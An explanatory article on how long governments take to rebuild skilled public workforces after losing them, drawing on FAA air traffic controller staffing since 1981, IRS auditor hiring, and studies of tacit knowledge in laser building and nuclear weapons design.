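# How long it takes to rebuild a skilled public workforce after it is lost

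## What does it mean to lose and rebuild a skilled public workforce?

A skilled public workforce does work that a government runs or pays for and that takes years to learn, such as directing aircraft, auditing large companies or building nuclear submarines. Governments have several times lost much of such a workforce through mass dismissal, purges, budget cuts or a halt in the work itself, and then had to train replacements. How long that took depends a good deal on what one counts as rebuilding.

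In August 1981 most American air traffic controllers went on strike, and the federal government dismissed those who did not return. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to replace them, and by 30 September 1985 it had met its goal of about 12,500 controllers. *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), shows that only 8,315 of them could work every position in their area unsupervised, compared with 13,205 just before the strike. After four years the FAA had rebuilt the workforce to its target size, but it still had over a third fewer fully trained controllers than before the strike.

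### What counts as recovery

A worker is fully proficient when they are allowed to do every part of the job without supervision. The FAA called this full performance level (FPL) in the 1980s, and now calls a controller who reaches it a certified professional controller. Headcount recovery is the time until the number of staff returns to its earlier or target level, regardless of skill. Proficiency recovery is the time until the number of fully proficient staff does so. Output recovery is the time until the amount of work done, such as flights handled or tax returns audited, returns to its earlier level.

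Headcount is the easiest of these to restore, because an agency can hire trainees and usually sets its own target. The FAA had 16,200 controllers before the strike, which it thought was more than it needed, and afterwards it aimed for several thousand fewer. By 1985, even its headcount had not returned to the pre-strike level.

The same gap between total staff and certified staff exists today. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* set a target of 12,563 controllers, after the FAA reduced its allowance for leave, training and other time away from controlling traffic. In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers in place and another 4,000 in training, of whom roughly 1,000 had certified before and were requalifying after a move. Including trainees, the FAA was well above its target, but it had about 1,500 fewer certified controllers in place than the target number.

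Output can recover before proficiency does, and measuring output alone can miss a loss of safety. *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986) reports that the FAA cut air traffic by about 20 percent after the strike and lifted the last of its special limits in December 1983. By the first half of 1985, the busiest facilities were handling over 7 percent more traffic than in the first half of 1981, but with fewer proficient controllers and a great deal of overtime. The Flight Safety Foundation, which advised GAO, concluded that the system no longer provided the same level of safety as before the strike.

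Headcount can also rise while output falls. Between July 1986 and September 1988, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, hired about 7,300 revenue agents, the auditors who examine its more complex returns. Training took 26 months, and IRS procedures called for one experienced coach for every three trainees during supervised audits. Many of those coaches would otherwise have been auditing. According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990), the IRS estimated that adding 1,000 staff-years would bring in no net revenue until the third year, while GAO's method put it in the fourth. In the next hiring drive, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2023 that experienced agents were again leaving audits to train recruits, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

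Measures that fall between headcount and proficiency can mislead. In the 1980s the FAA reported its progress to Congress in "operational controllers", which included trainees certified on as few as two positions. In April 1985 it reported reaching 82 percent of its operational goal at the centers that handle high-altitude traffic. Five months later, only 53 percent of the controllers there were fully proficient. In *FAA's Air Traffic Controller Work Force* (1986), GAO told the agency to stop using operational controllers as its key indicator and count fully proficient (FPL) controllers instead.

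The FAA's 2026 plan introduces the "CPC-equivalent workforce", a measure that gives trainees partial credit. Counting them is reasonable because they work the positions on which they have certified, so leaving them out understates what a facility can handle this month. But the measure is a weaker guide to rebuilding, because partial credits can raise the total while the number of people able to cover any position, or to teach, stays flat.

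### The stages of a rebuilding

Before anyone can be recruited, somebody has to decide to rebuild and find the money. This can take longer than the training. IRS staffing had been shrinking since fiscal 2010 because of budget cuts, and the large injection of new money came only with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which allotted $79.4 billion over ten years. Congress later took back about $21.6 billion of it, as TIGTA's *Communication Breakdowns, Hiring Volume Surges, and Aging System Integration Challenges Delayed Some IRS Hiring Efforts* (2024) notes. (TIGTA is the inspector general mentioned above.)

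Recruiting comes next, and money does not guarantee it. Government Executive's *Applications for revenue-generating IRS jobs are ‘far below’ agency goals* (2024) reported that the number of IRS revenue agents had fallen by 8 percent despite new funding, and that the agency could not find enough people with the right background to audit large corporations and the wealthy. The FAA, by contrast, has many applicants, but few reach its training academy. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), about 4 percent of the people without experience who applied between fiscal 2017 and 2022 started there.

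Vetting covers medical and security checks. Most successful FAA applicants get from application to an academy place in six to ten months, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). Some candidates need a further psychological evaluation, which has taken more than two years on average. In August 2024, about 1,200 of the 2,600 candidates in the pipeline were waiting for one.

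Classroom training for new air traffic controllers lasts four to six months at the academy in Oklahoma City and includes simulator work. More than 30 percent of trainees failed there in fiscal 2024, according to Transportation Department inspector general figures reported by the aviation news outlet AIN (2026).

The trainee then practices by directing real aircraft while an instructor, plugged in to the same position, is ready to take over. The trainee earns certification one position at a time. FAA officials told GAO that the whole process, from application to full certification, takes two to six years.

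The last stage, which is easy to overlook, is gaining enough experience to teach others. *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024), the FAA's standing order on the subject, normally requires controllers to have been fully certified at a facility for 12 months before instructing there. Including the route above, a new applicant therefore needs three to seven years before training someone else. The order reduces the requirement to six months for some simpler positions at less complex facilities with many trainees, where veterans are also scarce. The shortage after 1981 led the FAA to go much further in relying on inexperienced instructors. One controller told GAO about being assigned a second student, unwillingly, within eight months of reaching full proficiency.

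Each recruit goes through these stages in order, but across a workforce the stages overlap because new classes enter while older ones are still practising. The stage with the least capacity limits the pace of the others, so doubling the intake does little to speed up rebuilding if the instructors are already fully occupied.

### What speeds or slows it

Attrition is the share of staff or trainees who leave or fail in a given period. It slows rebuilding because agencies lose both new recruits and existing staff. Of the inexperienced recruits in GAO's 2017–2022 group who started at the academy, about 43 percent were neither controllers nor in training by 2024, so an agency that wanted 100 new controllers from such a group would have had to start at least 175. In fiscal 2025 the FAA hired 2,028 trainees, its largest intake since 2008, but lost 1,460 people from all causes, students included,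 for a net gain of 568.

The trainer constraint is the limit on new trainees set by the number of proficient people available to teach them. The National Academies found that the main obstacle to expanding the FAA's training capacity was a shortage of former controllers willing to work as contract instructors. Those contractors can teach only in classrooms and simulators, so controllers who are currently working traffic must still supervise trainees' practice. Training also takes managers' time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, estimated that developing staff to handle complex taxpayer accounts takes three years or more, assuming experienced managers are available to work with them.

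A reserve consists of former workers who could return and requalify faster than a new recruit could be trained. The FAA's closest equivalent is its separate hiring track for people who have already controlled air traffic in the military, at a contract tower or in an earlier spell at the agency. They skip the academy, and about 81 percent of those placed between fiscal 2010 and 2018 had certified by 2022. Their share of new trainees fell from 37 percent in fiscal 2019 to 20 percent in 2023. Skills also fade without use, and an FAA controller who has been out of practice for 120 days or more may need as many hours of on-the-job training as a beginner.

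A retained cadre is a small group of proficient workers whom an agency keeps in practice so that it can expand its workforce again. The cadre is valuable mostly because its members can teach recruits. At the IRS's ratio of one coach to three trainees, 100 auditors could coach 300 recruits at a time, though they would get little auditing done meanwhile.

Manuals and recordings can only partly replace teachers. They preserve explicit knowledge, which people can store and pass on in words, drawings, data or code. Skilled workers also have tacit knowledge, which they have not written down, and perhaps cannot write down, well enough for others to use. This tacit knowledge is lost when the last proficient workers leave, even if their files survive.

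### Four kinds of loss

The American air traffic controllers of 1981 are the standard case of a sudden partial loss, in which many proficient workers leave at once but some stay. Those who stay have to keep the service running and train recruits in the same working hours, so training capacity is most limited in the first few years, when the agency most wants to hire.

Slow attrition means that departures exceed recruitment for years, as they did at the IRS after 2010. The government never has to act on any particular day, which probably helps explain why the IRS waited twelve years for a large new appropriation. TIGTA (2026) reports that the agency hired nearly 19,000 people from outside in fiscal 2024 but has since come under a hiring freeze. Air traffic control has had a milder case. Budget cuts in 2013, a government shutdown in 2018–19 and the pandemic each reduced hiring, and the FAA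 ended fiscal 2025 with about 6 percent fewer controllers than in 2015, although flights had increased by about 10 percent by 2024.

A pause in the work can weaken a workforce even if nobody loses a job, because proficient people fall out of practice and recruits have no live work to learn on. Britain's gap in submarine building between its Vanguard and Astute classes is the main example, and nuclear weapons production and reactor construction have also stopped and restarted. Air traffic controllers had a smaller interruption during the pandemic, when the FAA kept as few people as possible in its facilities to protect its operations. On-the-job training slowed or stopped at many facilities, and most trainees certified late.

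When a government loses nearly all its skilled workers, too few remain to train enough replacements. It then has to bring in teachers from abroad or send recruits abroad to learn, and both are slow. The closest example is the departure of Belgian officials from the Congo after independence in 1960.

These kinds overlap. A long enough pause becomes a near-total loss once the last people who did the work have retired, and slow attrition can leave a small specialism with no staff while the agency's total headcount still looks tolerable.

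Artificial intelligence could cause a near-total loss of a skilled public workforce without anyone choosing it. If software takes over a public function and does it well, the agency has little reason to recruit, existing staff retire or find other work, and recruits no longer get live cases to practise on. If the agency later wants people to run the function again, it will need trainers, and there may be none left.

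## Why can skill not simply be written down and kept?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) quotes his best-known statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi used the idea to oppose state planning of science, arguing that officials could not direct research if it depends on knowledge personal to researchers. His observation is useful apart from that political argument. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride by handing over a list of instructions. Interviewing workers before they retire can save what they could have written down but didn't, but it cannot save this kind of skill.

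### The laser builders

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories where the technique originated. The laser was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

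Nobody Collins spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser, and even then their first attempts often failed and they had to go back. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

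Collins gave one reason years later in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between a heavy capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes in current). A circuit diagram shows the wire as a line but not how long it should be. People working from the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, so the wire was too long and the laser did not work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up beside the electrode, so they built one too.

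Written instructions could also make a task seem harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

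Some of this was ordinary secrecy. The laboratories saw each other as competitors, and scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early articles served mainly to claim priority. Collins also says that he picked a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was so new that few people had learned the relevant skills during their training. So the study is strong evidence that documents were not enough in this case, and weaker evidence that better documents would have failed. A far more detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers did appear later, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

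### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from writing it down. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, calls the book arguably Collins's most complete statement on the subject.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. People may be keeping it secret, assume the reader already knows it, or not realise that it matters. The short wire is one example, since a single sentence would have recorded it. Another is the habits of workers in American nuclear weapons plants, who learned to fill gaps in specifications that were never complete.

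Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but a rider cannot use them while riding. An air traffic controller's rulebook gives the minimum distance between aircraft, but the controller needs many hours of practice to learn to notice two aircraft converging among a dozen others and speak in time.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person has it only by taking part in that group. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, reports that Collins compares individuals to parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. A tax auditor who decides that a company's explanation is reasonable relies on what colleagues, courts and accountants currently accept, which changes over time. An auditor who came back after ten years would remember the old standard but would sometimes be wrong under the current one.

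Better manuals can capture relational knowledge, which could be written down but hasn't been. They do little for somatic (bodily) skill, which takes practice. To gain collective knowledge, a recruit needs to join a working group, and after a near-total loss no such group is left.

### Could a government forget how to make a nuclear weapon?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons, in an article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. They were answering the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the knowledge of how to build it will always exist.

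1. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge decays without practice, and it dies with its holders unless they have taught someone.
2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, above all a judgement that designers acquire by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their predictions fare in tests.
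3. If design and testing stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations) and nobody trained new designers, that judgement might disappear.
4. A government that wanted the weapons again could not simply copy old drawings and surviving examples. It would have to reinvent part of the skill, and there is no reason in principle to expect that to be easier than it was the first time.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. To support it, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. By then designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not think the programs had made their knowledge explicit. The programs only approximated the physics, and a prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good.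 Designers needed experience to know which results to trust. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but had not succeeded.

The interviewees also described what happened when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Designers relied more on their computers, and some senior people left. By several accounts, younger staff began to take the calculations as simply true. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons they had already built. The laboratories had become overconfident even though their files were intact and most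 of their staff had stayed.

The other main evidence is how long each country took to get from starting a weapons programme to its first test.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Team included people from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
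| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No sign of it |

The Soviet bomb programme is the closest there is to a test of whether written knowledge is enough on its own. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed description and diagram of the American bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the design centre. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

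Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. But even together they had not seen every part of the work, and they knew what the finished weapon should be like better than they knew how to make it. In 1944 planners had expected an atomic research establishment for both reactors and weapons to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

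Livermore's early record is ambiguous evidence that documents cannot replace skill. Its staff had access to Los Alamos's documents from the start in 1952, but its first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures may have been due to untried designs as much as to missing skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. Apart from Livermore, every programme had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design a weapon, so the dates do not show how long design alone took. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against the idea that the skill is strictly local. Many of the designers who called their judgement irreplaceable were resisting a ban on testing at the time, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with them about judgement.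 The interviewees had mostly worked on finely tuned modern weapons, and older, heavier designs left more room for error. Three of the four countries that later went from atomic to hydrogen bombs did it faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede, in a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. For these reasons, they decline to estimate how long reinvention would take.

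### Would reinvention be faster than invention?

Rebuilding the skill to make nuclear weapons would probably be easier in some ways than developing it the first time. The Americans of 1942 did not know that a bomb was possible, which everyone has known since 1945. The US government also published the names of the two materials that had worked, so the Soviet Union could concentrate on one of them at first. A country starting again after a long gap would know all this and have much better computers. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a machine as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

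Iraq is the best test of how much such advantages help. From the mid-1970s it ran a well-funded, high-priority nuclear weapons programme, bought much of the equipment it needed, and collected the published literature and relevant computer programs. In 1991 it still had no weapon, and its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. Its purchases had clearly not made up for inexperience, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 also contributed to the delay by disabling the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium.

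The comparison with the original American programme can also mislead in the other direction, because that programme had wartime urgency and enormous resources. A poorer country that took four or five years may have gained a great deal from documents and still finished more slowly. Records and computers probably save most of the time the pioneers spent finding out what would work, but much less of the time they spent learning to make it.

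These countries were also learning the skill for the first time, not recovering it. A country that had let its weapons skill lapse might still have retired designers and a civil nuclear industry, whose engineers know a good deal of relevant physics and metallurgy. Closer tests of recovery are smaller in scale, such as American efforts to resume making Fogbank, a secret warhead material, and plutonium pits, the cores of warheads.

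Benjamin Sims, another sociologist, argues that what counts as tacit depends on who is communicating with whom. He calls this a transactional view, and it means that being tacit is not a fixed property of a piece of knowledge. Collins's laser example supports this. A member of the Canadian laboratory that invented the device once saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A newcomer without his experience would have missed this. If Sims is right, a file that was complete enough for its author's colleagues becomes less so as people with the same training retire, and better archiving does not solve this problem.

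Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal, takes the argument to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In his view a lack of tacit knowledge will rarely stop a determined programme, but it will cause more early failures, raise the cost and add time, which gives other governments a chance to respond. He also points out that skill can move into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on each laboratory having a technician with the right touch. Now laboratories buy a machine. (AI systems might absorb other skills in the same way.)

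Some of the knowledge missing from written instructions concerns small details. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers whose uranium centrifuges kept destroying themselves, despite plenty of information about how to build them. By trial and error, the engineers traced the fault to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. They lost a number of machines and probably some weeks. Carrigan also found that countries building up nuclear expertise hardly ever recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories and then brought them home.

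Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how a country that disarms could make it hard to rearm. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, the work has stopped but the people, materials and institutions are still there, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the skilled people have gone or the materials no longer exist, and what is left no longer fits together. Ritchie thinks the American weapons complex was in weak decline in the 1990s, as senior officials lost interest and nuclear careers lost their appeal, until the government stepped in. He accepts that no amount of decline makes disarmament permanent, because a state that cared enough could probably rearm, whatever the time and cost.

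### Which skills should return quickly?

The theory implies that any public workforce should recover its laws, procedures, maps, drawings and data fastest, along with any skill built into equipment that people can still buy and run. Recruits should also learn faster from records when a related trade has survived. A tax agency that has lost its auditors can hire private-sector accountants, who will understand most of an old audit file. An agency whose work has no outside equivalent cannot count on finding recruits who understand its records.

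People should also relearn unrecorded tricks fairly quickly if their mistakes are obvious and do little harm. The laser builders had this advantage, and they could tell when a TEA laser worked because it could make the laboratory wall smoke. Trial and error is no use in a control tower, where a mistake could kill people.

Skills that depend on practice should take about as long to learn as they did originally, however good the archive is. A few surviving practitioners make a large difference because they can correct recruits as they work and show them things nobody thought to record. When the last of them leaves, the agency has to rediscover part of the job before it can teach it, so the rebuilding time should jump.

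Judgement in work where mistakes stay hidden is probably the slowest skill to return. After studying lasers, Collins studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He could not tell which of them had a working detector, because the physicists themselves disagreed about it. Public agencies do a lot of work that is more like detecting gravitational waves than building a laser, in that it is hard to tell whether it was done well. When an auditor misses a well-disguised tax shelter, for example, usually nobody finds out. A rebuilt workforce in such a field could be fully staffed and certified and still lack much of the old skill, because the certifiers would be new too.

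## How long does one recruit take to become fully proficient?

American air traffic controllers take two to six years to go from application to full certification, depending largely on where they work. A recruit sent to a small airport tower can finish in under three years. One sent to an en route center, where controllers use radar to direct cruising aircraft over large areas, usually needs about five. In fiscal 2024, 59 percent of students at the FAA's academy were training for a center.

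### From application to certification

The table covers recruits with no experience and is based on the National Academies' figures for fiscal 2024 and GAO's account of the training. The last row covers people hired in fiscal 2019 because many later recruits had not finished training.

| Stage | Typical time | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 5–7 weeks | 33% of applicants |
| Aptitude test | Part of the 6–10 months most successful applicants wait for an academy place | 38% of those eligible did not take it; 59% of those who took it scored too low for an offer |
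| Medical and security checks | Months, or over two years for some | About half of those who did well on the test |
| Academy | 4–6 months | At least 26% of the year's hires |
| Training at a facility | About 1–4 years | 9% of the year's hires |

Most applicants drop out before FAA training begins. Applicants must be US citizens, fluent in English and no older than 30, with a degree or a year's work experience. They also take an aptitude test of abilities such as memory, spatial reasoning and planning, and the FAA makes offers to those who score 85 percent or more.

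Some suitable applicants drop out because of the wait. GAO found that among people who applied from fiscal 2017 to 2022, 14 percent of those who passed every check and received a final offer turned it down. Officials and industry groups said that by then some had found other work or could no longer move at short notice.

AvBrief's *Modernizing ATC Is Not the Same as Staffing It* gives the totals behind GAO's percentages. Of 106,533 applicants in those six years, 2,258 remained at the end, or about 2 percent. That figure includes some who were still trainees, although John (2026), in *Why $148,000 pay can’t fix the air traffic controller shortage*, describes the 2 percent as people who completed their training. The count is approximate because GAO discarded 233 of 4,197 training records as unreliable.

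Nobody knows how well the aptitude test predicts who will succeed as a controller. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the FAA had not checked whether high scorers succeeded at facilities, because too few of them had certified by then. Many people who pass the test then fail at the academy. The test may also exclude people who could have done the job, but the FAA cannot measure that because it never trains them. The agency planned to have a new test ready in 2026.

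At the academy, all recruits take a 19-day course on flight, weather and air traffic procedures. Those assigned to towers then take a 37-day course, and those assigned to centers take a 59-day course. The FAA makes these assignments at random, before anyone has seen which work suits each recruit. The National Academies suggested assigning recruits later, when instructors could advise on the decision.

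Graduates then go to one facility, where they start in a classroom and simulator before training on live traffic. Managers can use them to staff the positions on which they have certified, but according to the FAA's workforce plan, trainees take longer to certify fully when they regularly cover positions this way.

### Why fewer recruits finish, and some take longer

Eighty-one percent of the people the FAA hired in fiscal 2010 eventually certified, compared with 61 percent of those hired in fiscal 2019, according to the National Academies. Both figures include experienced controllers, who certify at higher rates than beginners. Among 2019 recruits who came through the academy, only 46 percent certified at centers and 55 percent at towers and approach facilities.

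Most of the drop in the success rate happened at the academy, where failures rose from 7 to 21 percent of hires. Failures at facilities fell from 11 to 9 percent. Another 7 percent of the 2019 hires were still training when the National Academies counted, so that year's final success rate may be a little higher.

The decline was also uneven. The worst year was 2017, when 41 percent of hires failed at the academy and only 51 percent had certified by the time of the count. The FAA hired more people that year than in any other between 2012 and 2024. The National Academies note that academy failures generally, but not always, rise with the size of the intake. An agency that hires in a rush may therefore get fewer controllers per recruit, either because it accepts weaker candidates or because it teaches them less well.

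Training time rose only at the air traffic control centers. Recruits hired in fiscal 2010 took an average of 3.1 years from the start of training to certify there, and those hired in fiscal 2019 took 4.3 years, compared with the FAA's goal of three. Recruits also wait about six months between a provisional job offer and the start of training, so a center recruit now needs at least 4.8 years in total. At simpler facilities, the average training time fell from about 2.7 years to 2.1 over the same period.

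The pandemic probably explains part of the increase. People hired in 2019 were in the middle of training when many facilities slowed or stopped it. At facilities in the two most complex levels, the average had barely changed between the 2010 and 2015 hires. But recruits at simpler facilities also trained through the pandemic, and they finished faster than their predecessors. The National Academies did not settle on a cause and recommended that the FAA look for one.

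The FAA usually doesn't send beginners straight to the busiest airport towers and approach facilities, because too many of them fail there. They start at an easier facility instead. In fiscal 2018, controllers who later moved up had taken an average of 1.4 years to certify at their first facility, worked there for another 1.9 years, and then needed 1.6 years to certify at the harder one. The whole route took about five years, but for much of that time they were doing useful work as fully certified controllers at the first facility.

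Few people complete this route. Over 15 years it supplied about 78 controllers a year to the harder facilities, while towers and approach facilities of all levels lost roughly 400 a year to retirement, resignation and other causes. Another 118 a year were hires who had controlled traffic before joining the FAA. They could start at a hard facility and certify in about two and a half years.

### How other public jobs compare

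The FAA's *Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026–2030* gives two different accounts of how long it takes to train the technicians who maintain the radars, radios and other equipment that air traffic controllers use. In one place, it says a new technician takes two years on average to become fully certified. In another, it says training on at least one system takes two years, and certification on several takes longer. The second account is more informative because it distinguishes being able to do some useful work from being fully proficient.

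The table compares controllers and technicians with three jobs from earlier sections. The controllers' times start when training begins, so they leave out the months of vetting. The official sources are American and do not all measure quite the same thing. The figures for weapons designers come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with laboratory staff.

| Job | First useful work | Full proficiency |
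|---|---|---|
| Controller, simpler facility | On certifying for a first position | About 2 years |
| Controller, en route center | On certifying for a first position | About 4.3 years |
| Controller, busy tower or approach facility reached by transfer | About 1.4 years, at an easier facility | About 5 years |
| FAA equipment technician | About 2 years, on one system | 2 years or longer |
| Tax auditor (IRS revenue agent) | Supervised audits during training | 26 months of training in the late 1980s |
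| IRS staff handling complex taxpayer accounts | No figure | 3 years or more |
| Nuclear weapons designer | About 5 years | Perhaps 10 years |

The time to full proficiency is the better guide to how long rebuilding takes, but the time to first useful work matters more to an agency that is struggling to keep a service running. A technician who can repair one type of radar is valuable at a site with many of those radars, but cannot cover a night shift alone if something else fails. The FAA currently has 67 facilities where it cannot staff every shift. If no nearby technician is certified on a system that breaks, it stays out of service until a certified technician arrives.

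### What makes a job slow to learn

When a job requires a rare aptitude, this limits how many people can start training more than it affects how long each one takes to become proficient. If few people can do the job, an agency has to test many applicants and should expect many trainees to fail. It can partly compensate by advertising more widely. In 2026 the FAA aimed a recruitment campaign at video gamers, and more than 12,000 people applied within a day.

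Vetting adds waiting time without adding skill, so it should be the easiest delay to cut. The FAA now processes applicants continuously instead of moving them through each step in batches, which has saved some of them more than four months. It also added staff to review psychological evaluations and paid outside providers more to carry them out. In the ten months to June 2025, the queue for evaluations shrank by about 200 people, to about 1,000, even though the total number of candidates rose to 4,600.

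Local knowledge is much harder to teach quickly. A certified controller who moves to another FAA facility already knows how to direct aircraft but has to learn the new airspace. Certifying again takes about a year and a half on average, and not everyone succeeds. A national staffing total is therefore misleading. In fiscal 2024, some towers and approach facilities were well above their staffing targets, but no center had a surplus, and eight centers were more than 15 percent below target.

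The FAA has sometimes found it easier to transfer work to another facility than to find controllers willing to relocate. After failing for years to staff its New York approach facility on Long Island, it transferred responsibility for Newark's airspace to Philadelphia. The work still required controllers who knew that airspace, so the agency ordered 17 senior controllers to move to Philadelphia and paid them $100,000 bonuses.

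Other countries also recruit experienced controllers from abroad. John reports that Australia is offering them work visas, that Qatar has been hiring controllers from Australia, and that South Africa lost 28 controllers in eight months. This saves the hiring country the cost of basic training but leaves the country that paid for it short of controllers. The FAA cannot do the same because its controllers must be American citizens.

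Some jobs take a long time to learn because recruits seldom encounter the events they need to learn from. Nuclear weapons designers, for example, could develop judgement only as fast as their laboratories ran tests. Air traffic controllers have to be ready for severe storms and equipment failures, which instructors cannot arrange with real aircraft. Simulators can provide some of this practice, and the FAA is installing them at more towers partly to shorten training. A recruit who certifies quickly during a quiet year may still have little experience with the most difficult parts of the job.

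### Too few people to teach

The National Academies identified a shortage of former controllers willing to teach as the main limit on training capacity. That shortage is partly a result of earlier decisions. The academy could train about 1,800 people a year, but after 2010 the FAA hired only about 1,200 a year on average, so it seldom needed enough instructors to run the academy at full capacity. It let some instructors go during the pandemic, and when it wanted to expand, it had to find instructors as well as students.

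Almost all the academy's instructors are contractors who have passed 56, the age at which controllers must normally stop directing traffic. Many do not want to go to Oklahoma City for part-time work, and some stay only long enough to teach one course. In fiscal 2024, the academy also had 35 instructors who were FAA employees, but it had asked for 100. FAA officials told GAO that current controllers have to oversee some of the teaching, and that short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release them.

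USDOT, the FAA's parent department, reports that the academy increased its number of instructors by 15 percent in 2025. The FAA is also approving colleges to teach the academy's course, and had approved programs at ten by the end of fiscal 2025. Graduates of these programs can go straight to a facility, but the FAA expected to hire only about 25 a year at first.

The evidence for a shortage of instructors is weaker at the facilities than at the academy. The National Academies found no general pattern of trainees taking longer where fully certified controllers make up a small share of the staff, as would be expected if a lack of instructors were the main limit everywhere. They thought the problem might exist at some of the largest facilities, where managers may be short of instructors or may be using trainees to cover traffic instead of teaching them new positions. Officials told GAO that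 most facilities could cope with the trainees they were getting, but that a sudden large increase could strain them.

### What the record intake will produce

The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, which it says is the most in its history. Its academy graduated just over 1,300 people that year (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). The two figures cover different groups, because some recruits skip the academy and others were still there when the year ended. But the FAA had expected 743 students to leave the academy that year without graduating. If they did, they made up more than a third of everyone who left.

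The FAA's plan for fiscal 2026 to 2028 shows how slowly recruits become proficient. The agency intends to hire 6,900 trainees and expects to lose 5,307 people, including 2,288 academy students and only 717 retiring controllers. Total headcount would rise by about 1,600, but the number of fully certified controllers would rise by only 618, to 11,312, about 1,250 below the staffing target. Most recruits sent to centers during those years would not certify until after the plan ends.

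The gap would be much wider if the FAA had not cut its allowance for time away from traffic. It now multiplies the number of staff needed on duty by 1.87, which it says is more accurate than the old factor of 2.14. The old factor would have given a target of roughly 14,400. The agency also argues that it could close the remaining gap without more controllers if better scheduling raised the time each one spends directing traffic from four to five hours per eight-hour shift. That would not add anyone who could teach, and it might leave existing controllers with less time for trainees.

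The shortage is also a result of the FAA hiring too few recruits years ago. Robyn (2025), in *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them*, calculates that between 2013 and 2023 the agency hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its staffing model called for. Many of the recruits it didn't hire would now be experienced enough to teach.

For the next few years, the FAA can limit the shortage faster by keeping experienced controllers, who are already fully trained, than by training recruits. In fiscal 2025 it paid $12.3 million in bonuses, or about $31,000 each, to almost 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired but agreed to stay.

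## How long did it take to rebuild US air traffic control after 1981?

American air traffic control was handling as many flights as before within about two years of the 1981 strike, but the FAA probably needed 11 to 14 years to replace the fully proficient controllers it had lost.

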